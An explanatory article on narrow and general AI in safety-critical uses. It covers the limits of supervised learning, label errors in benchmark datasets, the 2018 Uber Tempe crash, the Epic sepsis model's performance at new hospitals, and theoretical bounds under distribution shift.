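# Narrow and general AI in safety-critical settings, and the limits of supervised learning

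## Narrow AI, general AI and safety-critical systems

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software built and tested for one task or a small set of tasks, such as finding tumours in mammograms or recognising pedestrians in images from a car's cameras. General AI can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody built it for. The difference is one of degree. Engineers are putting AI into cars, hospital equipment and aircraft, where a mistake can injure or kill someone.

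Much of the narrow AI in safety-critical systems learned from examples that people had labelled with the right answer, and it runs within rules that programmers fixed beforehand. Both the labels and the rules depend on people anticipating what the system will face. Researchers disagree about how serious this weakness is when conditions change, and about whether more general models fix it or add new dangers. They disagree partly because machine-learning researchers, philosophers and safety engineers use the same terms differently.

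### Degrees of generality

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technologies, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Its meaning has varied since then. Most definitions describe a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks, which sets a threshold but provides no way to compare the systems below it.

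Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", instead proposed a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at one task does not raise its rating. The examples below are those Morris and colleagues chose in September 2023.

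| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | online crowd work by people |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
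| 4. Exceptional | top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none in 2023 |

The right-hand column is out of date because language models have improved enormously since 2023. The layout has held up better. It shows that narrow systems can excel, since every system above the first level in 2023 was narrow. It also accommodates systems whose performance varies by task. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the day as Emerging overall but Competent at writing short essays.

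That unevenness matters for safety because a good average score can hide a dangerous weakness. Burnell and colleagues therefore propose scoring a system separately on ten faculties, including perception, attention and reasoning, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults. They add that such a profile cannot replace testing the system in the setting where people will use it.

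Writers sometimes call narrow AI "weak AI", which can be confused with the philosopher John Searle's use of the term. In 1980 Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things, and "weak AI" for the view that the computer is only a useful tool for studying the mind. Neither of his terms concerns the range of tasks a system can do. A machine that did every job a person can do without understanding anything would be general AI, but it would not support the strong AI claim.

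A count of tasks also leaves out how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations within a single task. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. "System-centric" generalisation covers situations that are new to the system, while "developer-aware" generalisation requires that they also be new to its developers. The stricter test matters because a car may seem flexible when it handles a flooded road only because a programmer foresaw the situation and wrote a rule for it.

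Chollet then sorts systems by how much novelty they can handle:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every possible position does not generalise at all, since nothing new can happen to it.
- Local generalisation, or robustness, covers new cases of a familiar kind. A classifier that learned from many labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and then sorts new pictures of the same sort, has it.
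- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers situations that the developers could not have foreseen, across a whole category of related tasks and without further human help. Chollet's examples are a car that can drive anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
- Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of it only in people and possibly other intelligent species.

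The two schemes describe a fully self-driving car very differently. Morris and colleagues class it as narrow AI, at level 4 or 5, because driving is a single well-defined job. For Chollet, the same car needs broad generalisation, because no fixed list can cover the situations that arise on a road. Both descriptions are right, and together they explain much of the difficulty with AI in safety-critical work, where a system may have to perform a narrow task in an open-ended range of conditions.

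In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI had arguably not reached broad generalisation. That judgement is now out of date, at least in games. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a descendant of the puzzles in Chollet's paper, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. Leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September OpenAI's model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not call this AGI. Unlike roads and hospital wards, the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and mistakes in them do not injure anyone.

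Such results lead some writers to drop the labels "narrow" and "general". Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, calls them quaint beside current models. They are quaint as two separate categories, but they remain useful as the ends of a scale, because anyone who must approve a system has to know which tasks to test it on, and for a very general system nobody can list them all.

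### Supervised learning and its central assumption

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that are each paired with the correct answer, or label. To build software that detects pedestrians, for example, engineers collect photographs, and people label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each label. A loss function then converts these probabilities into a penalty.

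One common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 for one photograph, 0.8 for another and only 0.1 for a third, the penalties are about 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.88. Most of that average comes from the low probability on the third photograph. The training algorithm goes through the whole collection many times, changing the parameters in small steps that tend to lower the average penalty.

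Statisticians call that average the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here f is the model, n is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th photograph and yᵢ is its label. The loss function ℓ compares the model's answer, f(xᵢ), with the label, and Σ denotes the sum over all the examples. The hat on the R means that engineers can calculate this quantity from data they hold.

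What they want to know is the true risk, the average loss over all the cases that the system could meet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

P is the probability distribution that describes how often each combination of photograph and correct label occurs. E is the expected value, an average that weights every case by its probability under P. Nobody can calculate R(f) directly because P is unknown.

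Engineers estimate the risk instead, usually on test examples kept out of training. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured rate on n independent test examples differs from the true rate by more than a margin ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 photographs and a margin of two percentage points, that chance is less than one in a thousand. Guarantees based on the training examples are looser, because the algorithm chose the model for its fit to those examples.

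All of these guarantees assume that the examples and the later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution P. If the photographs show dry streets in daylight and the car then drives through a snowstorm at night, the inequality still gives a bound, but the bound applies to dry streets in daylight. Such a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift, and there are several kinds. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, states that statistical guarantees on the loss exist but that their assumptions are violated in practice.

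A second problem would remain even if P never changed. Risk in these formulas is an average, so a rare mistake barely changes it, however severe the result. Unless the designers weight the loss, overlooking a child counts no more than mistaking a postbox for a child. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a model can have a low risk in the statistical sense and an unacceptable one in the engineering sense.

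### Narrow systems without labels, general systems with them

Narrow AI and supervised learning are distinct, though discussions often conflate them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, could only play Go, yet it learned without any human games, by playing against itself and adjusting to wins and losses. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. People still supplied the rules of Go and a definition of winning. Go is unusual in that both are exact and practice games are easy to run and harm no one. Emergency medicine has no such exact rules, and a program cannot be allowed to learn by trial and error on patients because its mistakes could kill them.

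By contrast, developers of large language models begin with self-supervised pretraining, in which the right answers come from the data itself. Carchidi gives the example of a sentence that begins "The dog chased the". If the model predicts "tree" and the text has "car", training shifts the model towards "car". People wrote the sentence, but nobody had to label it, so developers can use far more text than anyone could annotate.

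General models still depend partly on human judgement. The National Academies committee explains that developers typically follow pretraining with a phase of supervised or reinforcement learning that fits the model to particular tasks. The finished product can be quite narrow. For example, a network that first learned from unlabelled images may then learn to sort chest X-rays from a much smaller labelled set. An objection to human labels therefore does not apply to every narrow system, and a general model may inherit faults from the labels used in its final training.

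### Safety-critical systems and their limits

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or do serious damage, such as flight controls, ventilators, train brakes or a reactor shutdown system. No such system is free of risk. The National Academies committee, adapting its definition from international standards, considers a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, meaning the level society accepts for that use. The tolerable level for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service.

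The best-known safety standard comes from civil aviation, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for roughly 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

The National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent for machine learning on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, whereas safety standards require failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The comparison is a little unfair, since one figure counts mistakes per photograph and the other counts failures of a whole subsystem. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a 5% error rate would make 1,800 of them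 wrong. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the next picture or a radar reading would correct them. But the errors are not independent, and a model that misclassifies an odd object once will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. The committee's conclusion therefore still holds. The rest of the system has to allow for a component that is often wrong, and proving that the whole system then meets a target near 10⁻⁹ is itself a hard problem.

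One way to reduce the risk is to restrict where and when the system operates. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather, speed and type of user, in which a system is meant to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and never in snow. The standard scale of driving automation uses the same idea to distinguish Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within predefined limits, from Level 5 vehicles, which do so everywhere. Developers then present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the stated use.

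An operational design domain may not match the distribution P behind a trained model, because the domain is described in words and measurements, while P is defined only implicitly by whatever data the developers collected. For example, a man carrying a large mirror across a sunny, mapped, low-speed street is inside the stated domain but very likely absent from the training data.

There are four competing views on what to do about this. The first, represented by the defence analyst Mary Cummings, whose case against generative AI Carchidi summarises, is that systems that learn from examples cannot reason well enough under uncertainty to handle the unexpected. The second, closer to established engineering practice, is that a narrow system is safe enough if its developers state its limits, keep it within them and check that it stays there. Supporters of foundation models, the large pretrained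 models that developers adapt to many tasks, expect broader training to provide the competence that narrow training does not. Others think generality is the greater danger, because a system that can do many things can also fail in many ways that testers did not think to look for.

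## What people must supply to a supervised system

A supervised system built for one task depends on a series of human decisions. People choose the classes the model can pick from, the data it learns from, the label on each example and the loss that training reduces. They then set the probability threshold at which the system acts and write the rules for what it does next. A mistake in any of these decisions can cause harm even if everything else works.

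Programmers used to specify by hand which visual features a program should look for, but the National Academies committee notes that deep networks now learn these from data. People must still make many smaller choices, such as the type of network and the training schedule. In the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) gives a rough figure of at least fifty such choices for a typical project.

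### Classes and data

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. If z_k is the score for class k, its probability is

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), summed over every class j on the list

With scores of 2 for "vehicle", 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "pedestrian", the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to one, so a classifier with only these three classes will divide all the probability among them even when the object is a runaway horse. Adding an "other" class avoids a false label, but it gives the rest of the system no information about how the object is likely to move.

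Drawing up a list of classes is hard. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which most researchers use as its test set. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include pairs with the same meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". The team expected to fix its guidelines in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. About 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any class, so a model could not classify them correctly.

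The choice of training data determines which situations can affect the model. If no training photograph shows a person pushing a bicycle, training never penalises a mistake about one. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, points out that using a new sensor, or an old one in new conditions, requires a large amount of new training data. People also decide which parts of an image count. In KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes filmed from a car, the labellers marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects in them unlabelled.

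### What labels cost and how often they are wrong

Medical scans need specialists to label them, whereas almost anyone can label a photograph of a cat. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on each of 100,000 scans, the work takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years for one full-time doctor. Rare diseases add to the work, since specialists may have to read thousands of normal scans to find a few useful examples. Untrained labellers are a poor substitute, even in larger numbers. Volkov and colleagues cite research on hard-to-distinguish categories in which one expert label was better than the average of ten from crowd workers.

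Experts also disagree with one another. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) compared 6,900 diagnoses by 115 American pathologists with the consensus of a three-member expert panel. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75% of the time overall and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a growth of abnormal cells that raises the risk of later cancer. A model trained on one pathologist's diagnoses would therefore learn that pathologist's own boundaries between diagnoses.

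Developers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, which makes a doubtful case look certain. A "soft label" keeps the split instead. If seven of eleven people call a blurred shape a pedestrian, its label becomes 0.64 rather than 1, and training pushes the model towards that probability. Soft labels require many more answers. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) reports the work involved in relabelling the pedestrians in KITTI. Drawing a box around a person took about 44 seconds by the simplest method, and establishing what the box contained took another 125 seconds, across an average of 48 answers.

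Even the labels researchers use for testing contain many errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowd workers check each flagged example, or each one in a sample if there were too many. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, and was 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for a set of quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels the models had not flagged.

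Later work suggests the true rate for ImageNet is about twice as high. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every image from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, counting images that fit no class. Another 30% or so had a correct label but also showed objects from other classes.

Wrong labels limit what a test can prove. Suppose that 12% of the labels in a test set are wrong and that each image has exactly one right answer. A perfect model would score 88%, because it would disagree with every wrong label. A model that is right only 76% of the time could get the same score by matching all the wrong labels. A model that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100% and appear the best of the three. Because every departure from the labels counts as an error, the test cannot show that a model is more accurate than the labels. Showing that requires better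 evidence, such as a biopsy result or a patient's health some years later.

Real results show signs of this effect. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, an image model fitted to ImageNet's labels, and GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI. On the original labels, EVA-02 scored 91.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. On the corrected labels, EVA-02 barely changed, at 91.4%, but GPT-5.4 rose to 77.6%. Some of that gain came from more lenient marking, because the new scheme accepts any of several correct labels. But on images with a single correct label where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. One explanation is that EVA-02 had learned some of the labellers' habits along with the classes. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

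Label errors can also mislead engineers who study a model's failures to find its blind spots, because some apparent failures are mistakes in the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 supervised classifiers on the ImageNet images and picked out the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those for which relabelling gave a clear result, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object that the models had failed to recognise.

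The usual error in driving data is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, added about 60% more objects to KITTI. That figure overstates the problem because it includes tiny objects and those in the "don't care" regions. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which their annotators largely agreed, the missing objects equalled 2.4% of the original number, and another 5.5% had badly placed boxes. Their 2025 study found a higher error rate for pedestrians, with at least 18% of the labels missing or inaccurate. An unlabelled pedestrian harms training because the loss treats that part of the image as background and penalises the model for detecting the person.

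### From a probability to an action

Engineers may weight the loss to reflect which mistakes matter most, for example by multiplying the penalty for a missed pedestrian by ten. The model will then miss fewer people and raise more false alarms. People must choose the weight because it depends on a judgement about how bad each outcome is, which even correctly labelled photographs do not contain.

The decision threshold needs a similar judgement. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path. Let M be the harm from failing to brake for a real pedestrian, and F the harm from braking hard for nothing, which may cause the car behind to crash into it. The expected harm from not braking is p × M, and from braking it is (1 − p) × F. Braking is the better choice when

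p > F / (F + M)

If a missed pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above 1%. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. The calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so about one in ten objects given a 10% chance of being a pedestrian is one. If a model is overconfident, even a carefully chosen threshold will produce the wrong actions.

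In many systems, hand-written rules then determine the action. According to Cummings, the label an algorithm gives an object can trigger rules for how to treat it, such as stopping for an animal in the road. If nobody has written a suitable rule, correct perception may not help. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this and no ability to reverse, and the two vehicles collided.

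### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in enough detail to separate the mistakes in perception from the mistakes in the rules.

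Radar detected the woman in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB investigator's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software then predicted her path from her earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on her assigned class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and started again.

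| Seconds before impact | Assigned class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, outside the car's path |
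| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The woman was walking steadily across the road. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, and when her class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she was travelling along her lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

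The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber knew about the hazard but had not provided for it in the software. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block, and their training covered such people.

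The braking rules first applied 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently. In Tempe, the alert and gentle braking began 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

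By a rough calculation, the car would have reached her at about 17 mph if it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency. But because of the limit on how fast the deceleration could change, the car needed 1.4 seconds to brake that hard, which was longer than the time remaining. Even without the one-second delay, Uber's limits would have prevented most of the reduction in speed.

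The system therefore detected her but failed to classify her correctly, and classification is typically the part that such systems learn from labelled examples. The other failures came from design decisions to discard an object's history, leave out people who cross mid-block, delay braking, and not to brake hard when that would only soften an impact. The two kinds of failure are not fully separate, since one passage in the NTSB's report attributes even the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Either a stable "pedestrian" label or a rule that kept track of her positions regardless of label might have saved her.

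Uber later changed both parts. The new version kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for mid-block crossings and dropped the braking delay. The company reran the crash in simulation and reported that the software would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the collision. Because the new version combined all the changes, the result does not show which of them would have been enough. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

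The NTSB identified the operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. But Uber had designed the braking rules on the assumption that the operator would be attentive, another human input that turned out to be wrong.

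### Ways to reduce labelling

Besides self-supervised pretraining, engineers have several ways to get by with fewer labels. In semi-supervised learning, they train a model on a small labelled set and run it on a much larger unlabelled one. They then train on its most confident answers, say those above 95%, as though people had supplied them. People still provide the classes, the first labels, the confidence cut-off and a separate labelled test set. If the model is confidently wrong about something, the next round of training reinforces the error.

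A related technique trains the model to give the same answer when an image is slightly altered. People have to know which alterations do not change the correct answer. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian when a photograph is flipped left to right, but a "left turn only" sign becomes a "right turn only" sign.

Active learning saves effort by having people label only the examples likely to improve the model most, often those with the most uncertain predictions. These tend to be difficult cases, so the method still needs experts, though for fewer labels. It can also overlook examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) applies the same idea to existing labels, using a model's uncertainty to direct human reviewers to doubtful boxes. The potential benefit is large, since a manual check of 97 KITTI images for that study added 430 boxes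 to the original 566, nearly all of them around cars. But automatic methods for finding label errors are not yet reliable enough to replace a full check. In the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels.

A larger model can also supply the labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) examines difficult ImageNet images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. The researchers conclude that such a model now labels images better than untrained crowd workers, but trained people and a model together do better than either alone.

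That arrangement works only if people are willing to overrule the model. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2026 that annotators tended to accept a suggested class when they were unsure, though the effect varied and was weak or absent for KITTI. A small model trained on a large model's labels may also learn the mistakes in them. If the large model labels the test set too, its mistakes will count as correct answers, and the test will measure agreement between the models rather than accuracy.

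Simulation produces labels with almost no human labor, since a program that places a pedestrian in a scene already has the pedestrian's position on record. People must instead decide what the simulated world contains. If Uber's engineers had built a simulator in which everyone used the crosswalk, millions of simulated miles would not have exposed their software's failure to account for people who cross elsewhere.

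Volvo's own study of the Tempe crash relied on such assumptions. The car had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how that system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle, assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a real car of the same model. It drove the car towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

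## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

When a model is trained on examples from one distribution, P, and used on data from another, Q, engineers' options for handling the shift depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

The joint probability of an input x and its label y splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

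P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. Q splits into the corresponding terms.

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers for them do not: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A pedestrian detector that moves from Phoenix to Minneapolis will meet far more snow, but a photograph of a pedestrian is still a photograph of a pedestrian.
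- In label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the cases behind each label look the same: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Pneumonia is commoner in winter than in summer, but an X-ray of it looks the same in both.
- In concept shift, the same input has a different right answer: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). A fever and a dry cough often meant influenza in early 2019 and COVID-19 a year or so later.

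In practice, these kinds of change usually occur together. A new hospital may have older patients, different scanners and its own rules for recording a diagnosis. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) argue in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that a fixed model can remain useful outside its training distribution if the relationship between inputs and labels is stable, as it is when a physical mechanism produces it. Even then, the model may have learned an oversimplified version of that relationship from limited data.

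Label shift can make a test's results much less reliable even when the test itself doesn't change. Suppose a test for a disease flags 90% of ill patients (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in two hospitals.

| | 20% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
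| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. Nurses learn to trust the alarm in the first hospital and to ignore it in the second.

If the hospital knows how common the disease is, it can correct the model's probabilities without retraining. It multiplies the odds of illness by the new prior odds divided by the old ones. A patient with a 50% probability in the first hospital has odds of 1. For the second hospital, the correction multiplies those odds by (2/98) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.08, giving a probability of roughly 7.5%. This works only if ill patients look the same in both places. If the second hospital also sees milder cases, sensitivity falls too, and the correction is no longer accurate.

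### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic develops such models on data from a small number of hospitals, but hundreds of hospitals went on to use this one.

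Researchers usually evaluate these models by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed that result alongside later ones, including a study of nine hospitals where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

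At the alert threshold the Michigan team examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so for every 1,000 stays there were about 22 correct alarms, 159 false alarms and 44 missed cases.

New patients may explain only part of the gap, because the model had other problems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm that depends on the order comes late. They also point to outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a different definition of sepsis, which is closer to concept shift than to a change in the patient population.

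Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, the first version had fixed coefficients, whereas hospitals train the second on their own records, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and his co-authors tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site.

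The sites still differed after local training. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. At 60% sensitivity, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC of the four sites and a specificity of 96%, yet only 20% of its alarms were correct, because fewer than 2% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

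Some models keep their accuracy at new sites. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The company's index of general deterioration had an average AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported, although individual results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Its end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Accuracy can also fall within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on a second set of patients from the same institution, most of whom were treated later than the first set, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

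### What mathematics can and cannot promise

For pure covariate shift there is a standard correction, which gives each training example a weight according to how much commoner its kind is in the new conditions:

R_Q(f) = E[w(x) × ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P and w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Suppose snow appears in 1% of 10,000 training photographs but in 30% of the scenes a car will encounter. Each snowy photograph gets a weight of 30 (30% divided by 1%), and each of the others gets about 0.7. The correction is right on average, but 100 photographs carry 30% of the total weight. If the training set has no snowy photographs, the weight for snow is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

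A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. Two rules for labelling photographs as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" could agree on every photograph that could occur in training but give opposite answers for every photograph taken in snow. The training data are identical under both rules, so any algorithm will produce the same model whichever rule is true. If that model is wrong on 10% of snowy photographs under the first rule, it is wrong on 90% under the second. Collecting snowy photographs without labels does not help, because the rules differ only in how they label those photographs.

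People know that a pedestrian in snow is still a pedestrian because they know something about snow. Designers have to build this knowledge into the system as an assumption, through the choice of model, the preparation of the data or some physical law. It matters in practice whether that assumption is true.

Theorists have also tried to limit how much accuracy a model can lose. A classical result, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, take as their starting point, is that

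|accuracy under P − accuracy under Q| ≤ d(P, Q)

Here d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. If the training data contained no snow but 30% of the new conditions are snowy, and the two are otherwise the same, the distance is 0.3. For a model with 95% accuracy in training conditions, the bound then guarantees at least 65% accuracy in the new ones. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any accuracy.

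Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, found a finer bound that counts only differences the model could be sensitive to. Leaving out the error from finite samples, it is

ε_Q(f) ≤ ε_P(f) + D + λ

The first term on the right is the model's error rate in the old conditions. D is the largest difference, for any two models in the family that engineers are choosing from, between how often they disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. λ is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single model in the family achieves. With an old error of 5%, a D of 8 percentage points and a λ of 3%, the new error is at most 16%.

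To prove the bound, let g be the model that achieves λ. Under Q, the error of f is at most the error of g plus the rate at which f and g disagree. That rate is at most D higher than under P. Under P, f and g can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

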